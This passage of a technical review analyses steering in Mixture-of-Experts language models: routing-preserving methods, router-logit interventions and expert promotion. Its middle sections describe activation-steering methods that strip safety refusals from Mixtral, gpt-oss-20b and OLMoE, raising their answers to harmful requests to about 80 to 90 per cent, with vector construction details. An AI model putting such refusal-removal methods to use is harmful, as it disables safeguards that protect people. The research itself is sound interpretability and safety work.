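The loss of neighbouring facts also shows that stable routing alone does not protect a model's other knowledge. *MoEEdit* (Gu, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which edits facts by changing the experts' parameters, addresses this more directly. Like RARE, it uses the fact that only changes within the span of the router's rows can affect routing. But it restricts each update so that the experts' outputs stay the same on a chosen set of prompts, which protects the knowledge in those prompts as well as their routing. RARE has no such set and shifts the experts' inputs on neighbouring questions as much as on the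 edited one.

Gu and colleagues measure routing stability as the overlap between the experts selected before and after an edit, using the same ratio that Wang and colleagues used for mathematics solutions. *Scalable Knowledge Editing for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs via Tensor-Structured Updates* (2026) used the same measure after 1,000 edits to Qwen3-30B-A3B. On the edited facts, the overlap was 87 to 90 per cent with MoEEdit, depending on the layers, and 17 to 27 per cent with AdaLoRA, a general fine-tuning method. Reporting this overlap for RARE would show how much rerouting RARE prevents.

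### How eight directions could matter so much

Mixtral's router has eight rows, so its output depends on at most eight independent directions in the 4,096-dimensional hidden state. Removing eight directions from a random vector would reduce its squared length by about 0.2 per cent on average. Yet protection raised the success rate in Mixtral from 19.5 to 59.0 per cent.

Routing could account for this, because a small shift can change which of several nearly tied experts are selected, and each change matters more in a model that selects only two experts per token. Zhang and colleagues steer Mixtral at 20 layers, so even a small component of the steering vector that affects routing could disrupt much of the computation.

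The readable component may also be larger than 0.2 per cent. Ye and colleagues found that routers give the most weight to dimensions where the hidden state has large values, with an average correlation of about 0.6. Probes that used only the 2 per cent of dimensions with the largest values predicted the top expert with 38 to 78 per cent accuracy, compared with 1 to 4 per cent for random dimensions. Steering vectors built from differences between hidden states may well be large in the same dimensions. Mixtral was not among the six models in that study. Zhang and colleagues don't report the readable share for Mixtral, but it is easy to calculate as ‖QQᵀu‖² / ‖u‖².

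If this overlap is large, it also suggests an explanation that doesn't involve routing. Large shifts in these dimensions could disrupt the experts' computation regardless of which experts run. Projection would then help by removing a harmful part of the experts' input rather than by keeping routing stable.

RARE's correction also acts on more than eight directions across the model's layers. In Mixtral, it can act on eight directions at each of 22 protected layers, or up to 176 in total. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, 128 directions at each of 37 layers add up to 4,736, more than twice the 2,048 dimensions of the hidden state. Ye and colleagues found that the part of the state visible to the router changes substantially from one layer to the next, so the corrections at different layers need not all act on the same directions. Each correction returns part of the state to its clean value, which could make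 the steering gentler overall.

Another possible explanation is the strength of the vector, which Zhang and colleagues appear to have tuned with the protection switched on. The validation rates for the five kinds of vector were 58, 30, 40, 40 and 32 per cent, close to the test rates on protected Mixtral of 59.0, 29.0, 40.0, 40.5 and 32.5 per cent.

In the two-expert example, free routing gives an output of almost 2.25 at a strength just below 0.5. Projection gives 2.1 at a strength of 1, although it could also use a higher strength. In validation, the protected AffineGaussian vector still achieved 48 per cent at less than a third of its chosen strength. Nobody has published the equivalent curve for free routing.

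A steering vector that is too strong may fail because it damages the model in general. Zhang and colleagues tested for this with 228 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Average accuracy fell from 77.8 per cent without steering to 67.8 per cent with RARE. They do not report MMLU accuracy for the same vector when routing was free to change. A much larger fall in that case would suggest that the vector failed there because it damaged the model, though the change in routing could still have caused the damage.

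### Experiments that would separate the explanations

The most informative experiment would give the router and the experts separate copies of the steered state. The researcher could then project the vector in one copy and leave it whole in the other. In the example with two experts, the four outputs are:

| | Experts receive the whole vector | Experts receive the projected vector |
|---|---|---|
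| Router receives the whole vector | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| Router receives the projected vector | 2.9 | 2.1 |

Projecting the router's copy raises the output in both columns, while projecting the experts' copy lowers it in both rows. Here projection helps only because it preserves the routing. If it helped by removing a harmful part of the experts' input, the outputs in the right-hand column would be higher than those in the left-hand column. The ablation by Zhang and colleagues compares only the top-left and bottom-right cells, so it cannot distinguish the two explanations.

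Another control would remove the same number of directions, chosen without using the router, much as Athmaram and colleagues compared their chosen experts with random ones. For RARE, random directions would be a weak control in Mixtral, because removing eight of them barely changes the vector. They would be more informative in Qwen3-30B-A3B, where the router can read 128 of 2,048 dimensions.

The directions in which the hidden states vary most would make a stronger control. Labzin and colleagues compared them with an equal number of directions from the router's subspace. A simple readout recovered 98.9 to 99.9 per cent of the selected experts from the router's directions and 40.5 to 79.8 per cent from the highest-variance directions. The two sets therefore share much of the routing information but are clearly different. If removing the highest-variance directions improved steering as much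 as RARE does, the improvement would probably have little to do with preserving the exact routing.

Testing the projection and the later correction separately would also help, because the published ablation switches both on together and their effects partly overlap. At a layer that is both steered and protected, the correction removes any difference between the steered and clean states that would affect that layer's router. If the correction runs after the vector is added, the result is the same whether or not the vector was projected first. Given the numbers of steered and protected layers, at least 10 of the 20 steered layers in Mixtral and at least 16 of the 20 in gpt-oss-20b must also be protected. Running the correction alone would show whether the projection adds anything.

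The original code would make these experiments easier, but the paper's text does not link to any. Nobody appears to have published an independent replication of the frozen-routing result or of RARE. The nearest independent evidence points the other way: *Expert-Aware Refusal Steering* (Marbut, Olson and Wheeler, 2026) reports that routing did not inhibit steering in three MoE models without frozen routing.

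## Steering with routing left free, and the conflict with the frozen-routing results

Marbut and colleagues steered three MoE models with the method Arditi and colleagues developed on dense models. Steering worked in all three without intervening on the routers. Two of them, Mixtral and gpt-oss-20b, are also among the six models in which Zhang and colleagues found that steering achieved little unless they protected the routing. Marbut and colleagues first released their study as *Expert-Aware Refusal Steering* and later revised and retitled it, so the two titles count as one piece of evidence.

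### Ordinary steering in three models

Marbut and colleagues built their vectors as differences of means between harmful and harmless requests. They chose among the candidates using both how far each one shifted the model's predictions and its refusal score, which measures how much probability the steered model gives to words that typically open a refusal. They added the best candidate at a single layer, to every token of the request and the answer.

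The test used 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public test set. Each model received them with no system prompt (instructions that precede the user's message), with a short system prompt ordering it to refuse harmful requests, and with a longer one giving safety guidelines. Another language model, GPT-4o, sorted the replies into refusals, substantive answers and replies that were neither, such as garbled text.

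With steering, the models gave substantive answers to about 65 to 95 per cent of the requests, depending on the model and system prompt. Averaged over the three prompts, the rate rose from 0 to 81 per cent in gpt-oss-20b, from 20 to 82 per cent in Mixtral and from 50 to 92 per cent in OLMoE. OLMoE had the highest rate with steering but the smallest gain, because it already answered half of the requests without steering.

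gpt-oss-20b normally reasons before it replies, but Marbut and colleagues had it reply directly because their scores depend on the first word of the reply. The vector might work less well if the model could first reason about the request.

### Directions taken from individual experts

A vector computed from a layer's whole output cannot show which parts of the layer it came from, so Marbut and colleagues also computed a separate direction for each expert. Some experts receive few tokens, which would make their averages unreliable. To get each expert's output for every token, the researchers added a large constant to one expert's logit at a time, which raised its gate weight to nearly 1. An expert's direction vₑ is the difference between its mean outputs on harmful and harmless requests. Many of these outputs come from tokens that the router would have sent to other experts, so a direction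 may partly reflect inputs that the expert never learned to handle.

They steered either with one expert's direction or with the directions of all the selected experts together. The terms they applied to the layer's output have these forms:

- One expert: c · pₑ · vₑ
- All selected experts: c · Σ gᵢvᵢ

Here c is the strength and pₑ is the probability the router assigns to expert e for the current token, whether or not it selects that expert. The size of the push therefore varies from token to token, unlike with an ordinary steering vector. Each method ran once with a free choice of layer and token position, and once at the location already chosen for the full vector. When the location was free, the one-expert method was limited to experts that the router chose at clearly different rates for harmful and harmless requests.

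The table gives the percentage of replies that answered the request, refused it or did neither, averaged over the three system prompts. Some entries do not add up to 100 because of rounding.

| Steering | gpt-oss-20b | Mixtral | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 / 100 / 0 | 20 / 80 / 0 | 50 / 50 / 0 |
| Full vector | 81 / 9 / 10 | 82 / 9 / 9 | 92 / 2 / 5 |
| One expert, free location | 58 / 15 / 27 | 60 / 4 / 36 | 85 / 10 / 6 |
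| All selected experts, free location | 55 / 3 / 42 | 68 / 23 / 9 | 78 / 15 / 7 |
| One expert, fixed location | 38 / 3 / 59 | 18 / 48 / 35 | 90 / 7 / 3 |
| All selected experts, fixed location | 57 / 8 / 34 | 32 / 68 / 0 | 71 / 26 / 2 |

Marbut and colleagues found that expert-level directions recovered an average of 78 per cent of the full vector's success rate when their location could be chosen freely. At the full vector's location, the average was 54 per cent for one expert and 61 per cent for all the selected experts together. Individual results varied widely. On Mixtral, a freely placed direction from one expert succeeded 88 per cent of the time with no system prompt, 21 per cent with the short one and 72 per cent with the long one.

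These shares overstate the effect of the expert-level directions because they include requests that the model would have answered without steering. By the same measure, leaving OLMoE unsteered would "recover" 54 per cent of the full effect. If we subtract the unsteered rate from both figures and average over the three models, the shares at a free location become 73 per cent for one expert and 71 per cent for all selected experts. At the fixed location, they become 46 and 47 per cent. The corrected shares show no advantage in using all the selected experts rather than one.

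Safety instructions widened the gap between the full vector and the expert-level directions. At the fixed location, the two expert-level methods together recovered 76 per cent of the full vector's rate without a system prompt, but just under half with one.

### Whether the rest of the effect bypasses the experts

Marbut and colleagues conclude that refusal is not located in the experts alone, and they suspect that attention accounts for much of the rest. They compare the full vector with the combined expert directions from the same layer. The full vector also contains whatever was in the residual stream after attention and before the experts ran. A system prompt influences the reply through attention, which would explain why the expert-level directions lost so much of their effect when one was present.

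However, the residual stream at that point also contains the output of experts in earlier layers, so a signal missing from one layer's experts may have come from those earlier experts. The free searches suggest that it often did, since in 16 of the 18 the best expert-level direction came from an earlier layer than the full vector. The lower recovery at the fixed location therefore shows only that the experts in that layer do not produce the whole signal.

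The expert-level experiments also cannot show how steering works once the vector is in the model. Every vector in the table enters the residual stream after its own layer's experts have run, then reaches all later routers, experts and attention blocks. Its effect could therefore come from changed routing, expert computation or a bypass path. Subtracting a direction from an expert's output does not test how experts process a shifted input.

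A direction can also steer poorly for reasons unrelated to where refusal is located in the model. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) built steering vectors for Llama, Qwen and Gemma models from different parts of the text and kept the rest of the procedure the same. Average success ranged from 20 to 48 per cent. Similarly, an expert's forced outputs may be a poor source for a vector even if the expert contributes to the behaviour.

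In gpt-oss-20b, refusals explain little of the shortfall in success. Steering with one expert's direction at the fixed location reduced refusals from 100 to 3 per cent, below the 9 per cent left by the full vector. Its success rate was only 38 per cent because most of the replies neither refused nor answered. Mixtral fits the bypass explanation better, since it still refused 48 and 68 per cent of the requests under the two methods at the fixed location.

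Marbut and colleagues found that success depended heavily on the strength of the expert-level directions but did not rise steadily with it. They suggest that refusal may be entangled with other behaviour the model learned in the same stage of training, or that it may occupy a curved region of the hidden states, so that a push in a straight line enters the region and then leaves it. Switches between experts in later layers could produce the same pattern, as in the earlier two-expert example, where the output dropped suddenly at a strength of 0.5. Testing this would require routing data from the steered runs, which the study doesn't report.

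### Routing differences as a guide to useful directions

If certain experts were responsible for refusal, the router might choose them more often for harmful requests, and their directions might steer especially well. To test this, Marbut and colleagues ran 200 harmful and 200 harmless requests and counted how often each expert ranked first in its layer over the last five tokens. In gpt-oss-20b and OLMoE, most experts ranked first about equally often for both kinds of request, but a few showed large differences. In Mixtral, the differences were spread more evenly.

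These differences barely predicted which directions would be useful. A useful direction lowers the refusal score, so a good predictor would have a strongly negative correlation with that score. Across the nine combinations of model and system prompt, the rank correlation between an expert's routing difference and the refusal score of its direction ranged from −0.35 to 0.32, and it was negative in only three.

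They also compared experts with large routing differences to experts chosen at random from the rest, using short replies to 25 requests. The experts with large differences did significantly better only in gpt-oss-20b, where their directions succeeded 32 per cent of the time on average without a system prompt, compared with 12 per cent for the random experts. In Mixtral with the short system prompt, the experts with large differences did worse, at 4 per cent compared with 21 per cent.

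This is evidence against using a log of expert selections to find the experts responsible for a behaviour. It does not show whether steering works through routing, because all the counts come from unsteered models. A steering vector could still work by sending tokens to experts that the model uses equally often for harmful and harmless requests.

### Two sets of results for the same models

The table compares ordinary steering in the two studies. For Zhang and colleagues it gives their results with RepE.

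| | Marbut and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Mixtral, unsteered and steered | 20% and 82% | 12.0% and 19.5% |
| gpt-oss-20b, unsteered and steered | 0% and 81% | 6.5% and 9.0% |
| Vector | difference of means | main direction of variation |
| Layers steered | one, chosen by its effect on the model's predictions | apparently 20, chosen by how far the two means differ |
| Tokens steered | all prompt and answer tokens | not specified for harmful requests |
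| Strength | the unscaled difference | RepE's recommended setting |
| Test requests | JailbreakBench | JailbreakBench and MaliciousInstruct |
| Judge | GPT-4o | HarmBench classifier |

The difference is about 60 points on Mixtral and 70 on gpt-oss-20b. The AffineGaussian vector with free routing did hardly any better than RepE, so the choice of RepE as the baseline does not explain the difference. Refusal is the only behaviour both studies tested, so the conflict is confined to it. Only Zhang and colleagues report results for truthfulness and factual editing.

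### What could explain the difference

The choice of test requests cannot explain most of the gap. If Zhang and colleagues used 200 requests, as their percentages suggest, and half came from JailbreakBench, RepE succeeded on 39 requests with Mixtral and 18 with gpt-oss-20b. Even if all those successes were on JailbreakBench requests, the rates on that set would be 39 and 18 per cent, far below 82 and 81.

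The difference in judges is also unlikely to be the main cause. Marbut and colleagues asked six people to classify about 750 replies by the same rules as their judge, GPT-4o. People counted 51 per cent as substantive answers, and GPT-4o counted 55 per cent. The HarmBench classifier used by Zhang and colleagues may be stricter, but it did not always give lower scores. Unsteered gpt-oss-20b scored 6.5 per cent in their tests and 0 in those of Marbut and colleagues. Scoring one set of replies with both judges would measure the difference directly.

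Zhang and colleagues computed all their vectors from the last token of the prompt, and the search by Marbut and colleagues selected the same token for the full vector in all nine settings.

The studies may, however, have steered different tokens. Zhang and colleagues limited truthfulness steering to the first five decoding steps and do not say how many steps they steered for harmful requests. Other work on refusal steers for longer. For example, *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) adds its vector to every generated token. A short steering period could weaken the effect, but RARE steered the same tokens as RepE and reached 59 per cent on Mixtral, so the period was long enough for steering to work with protected routing.

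The direction of the vector may matter less than expected. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) found that steering with clearly different directions for different kinds of refusal had broadly similar effects. But Zhang and colleagues found that the choice of vector made a large difference, even with protected routing.

How each study selected its vectors probably matters more. Marbut and colleagues tested every candidate with free routing and kept the one that worked best. If some candidates sent tokens to unsuitable experts, the search would have discarded them without anyone checking the routing. This procedure can therefore succeed even if routing drift ruins most candidates. Zhang and colleagues chose layers by how clearly the contrasting examples differed there, which does not show whether a vector disrupts the routing.

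The number of steered layers affects how much of the routing the vector can disturb. Marbut and colleagues added their vector around the middle of each model or later, so at least half of the routers never received it. Steering at 20 layers reaches most of the routers in Mixtral and gpt-oss-20b, and the changes can build up from one steered layer to the next.

Steering many layers does not always fail, though. In *Refusal Steering*, García-Ferrero, Montero and Orus (2025) steered Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Thinking, an 80-billion-parameter MoE model, to stop it refusing politically sensitive questions. They left the routing free and report that the model almost completely stopped refusing them. They found they had to spread the steering over several layers, with a small strength at each. They chose the strength and the number of layers together, to remove enough refusals while changing ordinary conversations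 least. Their model and their kind of refusal differ from those in the other two studies, but the result makes it unlikely that the number of layers alone explains the difference.

The remaining possible explanation is steering strength. In the comparison with and without RARE, Zhang and colleagues made the AffineGaussian vector 1.75 times as long as the difference between the means and applied it at 20 layers of Mixtral. If these additions all entered the residual stream and pointed the same way, they would total about 35 times the length of that difference, compared with one times for Marbut and colleagues. The true ratio is probably much smaller, because vectors from different layers do not align perfectly and may not have entered the residual stream at all. Still, the strength appears to have been tuned with RARE on, so it could easily be too high with RARE off.

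RepE's MMLU results suggest that the steering strength was wrong in different ways for the two models. In gpt-oss-20b, RepE lowered accuracy from 90.8 to 62.7 per cent while raising compliance by only 2.5 points, so the vector was strong enough to damage the model without producing the intended behaviour. In Mixtral, accuracy fell from 68.0 to 64.5 per cent, which is within the margin of error for 228 questions, so the vector may have been too weak. RARE kept accuracy in gpt-oss-20b at 81.1 per cent, but it used a different vector, so we can't tell from this comparison whether the damage came from changed routing.

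The most plausible explanation is that each team selected its vectors and strengths for the routing condition in which it reports success. Marbut and colleagues searched with free routing, and Zhang and colleagues appear to have tuned with protected routing. Both sets of results could then be correct, since routing drift might be harmless for a carefully chosen vector at one layer but severe for strong vectors at 20 layers.

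### Success with free routing does not rule routing out

Marbut and colleagues write that the complex routing of MoE models does not inhibit steering. Their success rates support this for the vectors they selected. But they never froze the routing, so their results give only the total effect. Very different mechanisms could raise Mixtral's rate from 20 to 82 per cent. These are three hypothetical examples:

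| What the vector does | Clean | Steered | Frozen routing | Transplanted routing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acts without any help from routing | 20 | 82 | 82 | 20 |
| Acts entirely by changing the routing | 20 | 82 | 20 | 82 |
| Acts despite harmful changes in routing | 20 | 82 | 95 | 12 |

In the third example, steering works well even though routing drift reduces its effect by 13 points. An experimenter who ran only the clean and steered versions would see the same result in all three examples.

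*THESIS-MoE* (2026) provides some evidence for the first mechanism from another behaviour, sycophancy, which is the tendency to agree with the user even when the user is wrong. A baseline that changed the routing removed only part of the sycophantic shift. Editing the activations removed most of it in a model where the routed experts showed no usable contrast between sycophantic and other replies. This suggests that a behaviour can change without a distinctive set of experts, but this was not a frozen-routing test either.

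A first step that takes little compute would be to repeat the successful runs of Marbut and colleagues and count how many tokens change experts after the steered layer. If almost none do, changes in routing are unlikely to explain the success, and there is little conflict with the results of Zhang and colleagues, who studied vectors that disturb the routing. If many do, steering can work despite large changes in routing, though the count alone would not show whether those changes helped.

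### An experiment that could settle the question

A decisive experiment would apply one vector in all four runs on Mixtral and gpt-oss-20b, the models the two studies share. The difference of means at the last prompt token is a natural choice, since both studies used it in some form. The frozen run should fix both the expert indices and the gate weights for every token at every layer. All runs should use the same requests and the same judge, which should count garbled replies separately from refusals.

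The researcher should again tune the steering strength separately for free and frozen routing, with the same limit on side effects for both. But separating the effect of routing from other effects requires the same strength in all four runs. She can do both by running all four at every strength on a common scale, then using the results to find the best outcome for each condition and the decomposition at any chosen strength.

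She should repeat the experiment with the vector at one layer and at 20. For the one-layer version, she should search for the best layer twice, once with free routing and once with frozen routing, because a search under one condition favours that condition. She should choose the layer and strength using validation requests, and measure the final rates on separate test requests.

The main explanations predict different results:

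| Explanation | Best results with free and frozen routing | Transplanted routing | As strength increases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert computation or bypass paths produce the effect | about equal | close to the clean run | both curves rise and fall together |
| Changed routing produces the effect | frozen is close to the clean run | close to the steered run | only the free-routing curve rises |
| Routing drift suppresses steering at every useful strength | frozen is clearly better | at or below the clean run | the free-routing curve stays low |
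| Routing drift does harm only at high strengths | about equal | falls below the clean run at high strengths | the free-routing curve falls first |

If neither the frozen nor the transplanted run reproduces the effect, the effect depends on the changed routing and the shifted inputs together. Separating expert computation from the bypass paths requires another run in which the routed experts receive clean inputs at every layer.

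The results could also differ between the one-layer and 20-layer versions. If routing made no difference when the vector was applied at one layer but suppressed its effect when it was applied at 20 layers, each study's findings would hold for its own kind of steering. If free routing worked as well as frozen routing at 20 layers once the strength was properly tuned, most of RARE's advantage would come from how Zhang and colleagues set the strength.

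With 200 requests per run, a 10-point difference is about two standard errors if we treat the runs as independent. This sample is large enough to detect an effect near the 40 points that Zhang and colleagues report. Detecting a 5-point contribution would take about 800 requests per run, or somewhat fewer if the analysis compares the runs request by request.

The same design works for behaviours other than refusal, such as truthfulness and formality, which fixed replies make easier to measure. Testing these behaviours would show whether the answer for refusal holds for them too.

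## Changing the routing without a steering vector

A steering vector changes both the routing and the experts' inputs. Several research groups have instead edited the router's scores directly, without adding anything to the hidden state. Their experiments show that changing which experts are used can affect the format and topic of a model's text and how closely it follows a document. They don't show whether a steering vector changes behaviour in the same way.

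### Forcing tokens onto a chosen path

Athmaram and colleagues built on Ye and colleagues' finding that tokens with related meanings or functions often take the same path through the experts. To build a path for religion, they ran words such as "prayer" and "scripture" through Qwen3-30B-A3B and noted which expert ranked first for each word at each layer. The expert that ranked first for the most words became that layer's target. While the model generated text, they added a constant, usually 8, to the target's logit in layers 16 to 31. This put the target among the selected experts, and the router chose the other seven as usual.

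They measured the probability of the intended words or characters as the next token, and the share of the model's generated text that those words or characters made up. Their main control was a random path, with one randomly drawn expert per layer and the same bias.

The largest change in the text came from a format path. A colon can introduce a variable's type in Python code or separate hours from minutes in a clock time. Athmaram and colleagues gave the model code ending in a type colon and forced it onto the clock-time path in layers 8 to 39. Digits rose from 8.7 per cent of the output without steering to 79.2 per cent, compared with 1.8 per cent on the random path. The paper reports a 44-fold increase over the random path, but forcing random experts suppressed digits. The increase over the unsteered model is about ninefold.

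However, the model did not always write clock times. One continuation was the string 188108824081, so the path seems to encode a tendency to write digits rather than the idea of a time. The method also worked for other uses of the colon. Athmaram and colleagues tested all six switches between three uses, and each raised the characters typical of the new use to between 2 and 40 times their level on the random path.

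Topic paths had a much weaker effect on the text. For religion, the researchers built the path from Chinese words and measured English ones, which share no tokens with them, so the model could not raise the score by repeating the words that defined the path. Across 60 neutral openings such as "Let me tell you about", the probability of religion words was 7.1 times its level on the random path. For a second list of words, not used to build the path, it was 12.4 times the random level. But the probability rose only from 0.12 to 0.83 per cent, and the text changed little. A path for money raised the probability of money words to 3.6 times the random level, but their share of the generated text stayed near 1 per cent.

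Athmaram and colleagues tried nine topics. Religion and money responded strongly and law weakly, while medicine, nature, food, travel, emotion and time did not respond reliably. Neither how common a topic's words were nor how distinct their representations were predicted which topics responded. The path for nature made nature words less likely and religion words more likely. The experts that a topic's words use most often are therefore not always the ones that make a model write about that topic.

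### Why the format lasted and the topic did not

Athmaram and colleagues suggest that digits reinforce themselves. Once the model has written one, the digit becomes part of the context and makes another more likely. To test this, they forced the clock-time path during only part of a 12-token continuation:

| Tokens steered | Digit share of the output |
|---|---|
| None | 8.5% |
| First only | 21% |
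| First four | 60% |
| All after the fourth | 41% |
| All | 79% |

A rough calculation supports their explanation. If steering turned each of the first four tokens into a digit and the other eight stayed at the unsteered rate, digits would make up about 39 per cent of the output, assuming all tokens are equally long. The actual share was 60 per cent, so the model must have written many digits after the steering stopped. When steering started late, the share was lower than the same calculation allows. Eight steered tokens could have produced about 70 per cent digits but produced 41 per cent, probably because the model had already begun to write a type.

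Athmaram and colleagues offer the other half of the explanation, that religion words do not reinforce themselves, only as a hypothesis. The low probabilities alone may explain the result. If each token has a 0.83 per cent chance of being a religion word, a 12-token continuation will contain one only about a tenth of the time, so there is rarely anything to reinforce. In a separate test at the same bias, the clock-time path gave its own tokens a probability of 46 per cent. To test whether topics can sustain themselves too, one could write a single religion word into the text, remove the bias and count the religion words that follow.

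### Expert identity and gate weight

Adding a bias to a router logit changes more than the selection. In the four-expert example, the logits are 2, 1, 0 and −1, with k equal to 2 and Mixtral's rule for the gate weights. A bias on expert 3 has these effects:

| Bias on expert 3 | Its logit | Selected experts | Its gate weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 and 2 | not selected |
| 1.1 | 1.1 | 1 and 3 | 0.29 |
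| 3 | 3 | 1 and 3 | 0.73 |
| 8 | 8 | 1 and 3 | 0.998 |

A bias just above 1 is enough to select expert 3. Increasing it further doesn't change which experts are selected, but shifts weight from expert 1 to expert 3 until the layer's output comes almost entirely from expert 3.

The same thing happened in Qwen3-30B-A3B. Athmaram and colleagues found that their bias raised the target expert's gate weight to about 0.96, leaving 0.04 for the other seven experts. Without any bias, the top-ranked expert has a weight of about 0.42. Raising the bias from 6 to 8 increased the probability of clock-time tokens from 14 to 46 per cent. The obvious cause is the extra weight on the target, since a bias of 6 already ranked it first at every steered layer.

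This is a confound, because the behaviour might change whenever one expert dominates a layer, whichever expert it is. Athmaram and colleagues therefore set the weight directly and also tried other experts. The table gives the probability of religion words as a multiple of its level in the comparison condition, with 95 per cent intervals where the paper reports them:

| Condition | Compared with | Original words | Held-out words |
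|---|---|---|---|
| Religion experts, weight set to 0.42 | no steering | 3.45 (1.44 to 9.82) | 2.91 (0.76 to 5.52) |
| Religion experts, weight set to 0.125 | no steering | 0.95 (0.49 to 1.81) | not reported |
| Religion experts, full bias | experts selected equally often | 3.7 | 7.4 |
| Religion experts, full bias | experts with equally large outputs | 6.6 | 1.5 |

The two matched comparisons show that identity matters when one expert dominates. A large gate weight alone therefore cannot explain the religion effect.

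The evidence at ordinary weights is weaker. The researchers set the target's weight before the layer rescaled all eight weights to sum to 1, so 0.42 became 0.55 and 0.125 became 0.27. The effect was clear at 0.55 and absent at 0.27. The natural weight of 0.42 lies between the two, so neither test shows what happens there. On the held-out words, the interval for the larger weight includes 1, the value that indicates no effect.

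The intervention is also unnatural because the bias keeps every token on the religion path for 16 layers in a row. At a typical layer, only 47 per cent of religion tokens share the same top expert, so a real religion token follows that path through only some of the layers.

### Where in the model routing matters

The effect depended on depth as well as weight. Forcing the clock-time path in the middle layers gave clock-time tokens a probability of 41.8 per cent, against 7.6 per cent in the early layers and 8.8 per cent in the late ones. The religion path also worked only in the two middle windows of eight layers. Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) found in *Steering MoE LLMs via Expert (De)Activation* that the experts most closely linked to safety and to the use of documents also cluster in the middle layers.

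Language follows a different pattern. In *Understanding Multilingualism in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs*, Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026) prevented Qwen3-30B-A3B from selecting the experts it uses mainly for one language, then tested it on mathematics problems in that language. Average accuracy over eight languages fell by 11.4 points when they blocked these experts in the early layers, by 6.1 in the late layers and by 0.9 in the middle. With the early block, accuracy in Swahili fell from 54.8 to 6.8 per cent. However, the middle layers contain fewer of these experts, which may explain why blocking them there had less effect. Blocking equal numbers of experts at each depth would test this. Similarly, Athmaram and colleagues could not steer the language of the output through the middle layers.

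### Differences between four models

Athmaram and colleagues repeated the religion test in three more models. They also counted how many of six topics had a path of their own:

| Model | Selected / routed experts | Topics with their own path | Religion words, relative to the random path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 8 / 128 | 6 of 6 | 7.1 |
| OLMoE | 8 / 64 | 6 of 6 | 1.3 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 4 / 60 | 3 of 6 | 3.2 |
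| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 6 / 64 | 5 of 6 | 0.2 |

They conclude that steering depends on whether a topic has its own path, but the table supports this poorly. OLMoE has separate paths for all six topics but responded less than Qwen1.5-MoE, which has them for three. They suggest that promoting any single expert in DeepSeek-V2-Lite would not concentrate a topic, because no router bias can switch off the shared experts. That is plausible, but the models also differ in size and training data.

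Part of the difference comes from how the gate weights are scaled. OLMoE does not rescale the weights of its selected experts, which normally sum to about 0.4. The bias raised the sum to about 0.98, so it enlarged the layer's output as well as changing which experts were selected. With the larger sum, the clock-time path had no effect on the digit share. When Athmaram and colleagues scaled the weights back to their usual total, the share rose from 4.3 to 28.1 per cent.

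Even then, only 4 of 40 outputs began with a valid time. The unmodified model assigned the steered text a typical probability of about 0.3 per cent per token, compared with 45 per cent for its own text. The religion effect in OLMoE also disappears when the baseline is the unsteered model. Religion words had a probability of 0.32 per cent in the unsteered model and 0.30 per cent on the religion path.

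### Promoting and suppressing experts linked to a behaviour

SteerMoE, a method from Fayyaz and colleagues, uses a gentler rule. It raises a promoted expert's score to just above the highest in the layer and lowers a suppressed expert's score to just below the lowest. In the four-expert example, promoting expert 3 this way would give it a weight of about 0.50 instead of 0.998. The promoted expert runs, but the expert the router originally scored highest gets nearly as much weight.

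They chose experts by comparing how often each one ran on two kinds of text. For faithfulness, meaning that an answer follows the document supplied with the question, they gave the model the same questions with and without the document. They promoted experts that ran more often on the question when the document was present, and suppressed those that ran more often without it.

In Qwen3-30B-A3B, accuracy rose from 28 to 45 per cent on a test where the model should point out that the documents contradict one another. It rose from 47 to 59 per cent on a test where the model should admit that the document does not contain the answer. Accuracy on an ordinary reading test stayed at 95 per cent. Across all models and tests, the largest gain was 27 points, although OLMoE's score fell from 97 to 94 per cent on one benchmark.

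To make models safer, Fayyaz and colleagues identified the experts that ran more often on refusals than on harmful answers to the same requests, and promoted them. The share of safe replies rose by up to 20 percentage points. On one set of harmful instructions, Mixtral's share rose from 66 to 80 per cent. All the models still complied with 100 harmless instructions whose wording could look suspicious, so the gain did not come from refusing everything. The baseline was the unsteered model, so these comparisons don't show how much the choice of experts mattered.

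Wang, Fayyaz and Peng (2026) included a test with random experts in *Routes of Reasoning*. They studied models that reason at length before answering and often keep checking an answer after finding it. GPT-5.5 labelled each sentence of the reasoning as one of six behaviours, such as planning, carrying out a step or reflecting on earlier work. The researchers then identified the experts that ran unusually often during each behaviour and changed their scores using the SteerMoE rule. They chose the experts for each benchmark using separate development problems.

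All the settings they selected suppressed planning experts. Across four models and four benchmarks, this shortened the output by a median of 30.4 per cent, and accuracy never fell by more than half a point. Suppressing the same number of random experts made the output longer in 14 of the 16 model-benchmark combinations, so the reduction depended on which experts they suppressed. A written instruction to be concise shortened the output less in every combination.

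The behaviour an expert was linked to did not reliably predict the effect of suppressing it. Suppressing the experts linked to reflection made the output of Qwen3-30B-A3B 5 per cent longer on 100 mathematics problems, although it might be expected to reduce checking. Suppressing 200 planning experts, about 3 per cent of the model's experts, made the output 22 per cent shorter. The model still made plans, but the plans changed. To show this, Wang and colleagues took reasoning from another model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and restarted it at 314 points after the first answer. With normal routing, the next plan was to open a new line of thought in 23 cases and to finish in another 23. With planning experts suppressed, it was to open a new line of thought in 11 cases and to finish in 68. Most of the other plans fitted neither category.

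Suppression shortened the output almost entirely after the first answer. Suppression before that point reduced the average number of tokens needed to reach the answer only from 441 to 422. Suppression afterwards reproduced the full reduction in total length and raised accuracy from 84 to 97 per cent. That gain is hard to reconcile with the full benchmark, where the same suppression added only 0.4 points, and the smaller test used just one attempt at each of 100 problems.

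When the researchers suppressed planning experts for only a short stretch, the postponed check tended to return after the suppression ended. In the digit experiment, by contrast, a few steered tokens changed the rest of the output. A brief change of routing thus lasts when the text it produces makes the new behaviour more likely to continue, and fades when the reason for the old behaviour is still in the context.

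### Experts that write in a single direction

The strongest effects of single experts come from much smaller models. *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* describes models trained only on Wikipedia text, with 76 to 84 million parameters, about 1/400 the size of Qwen3-30B-A3B. Each of their eight layers has 1,024 very simple experts. An expert measures how far the hidden state points in one direction, passes that number through an activation function, and adds the result along another fixed direction.

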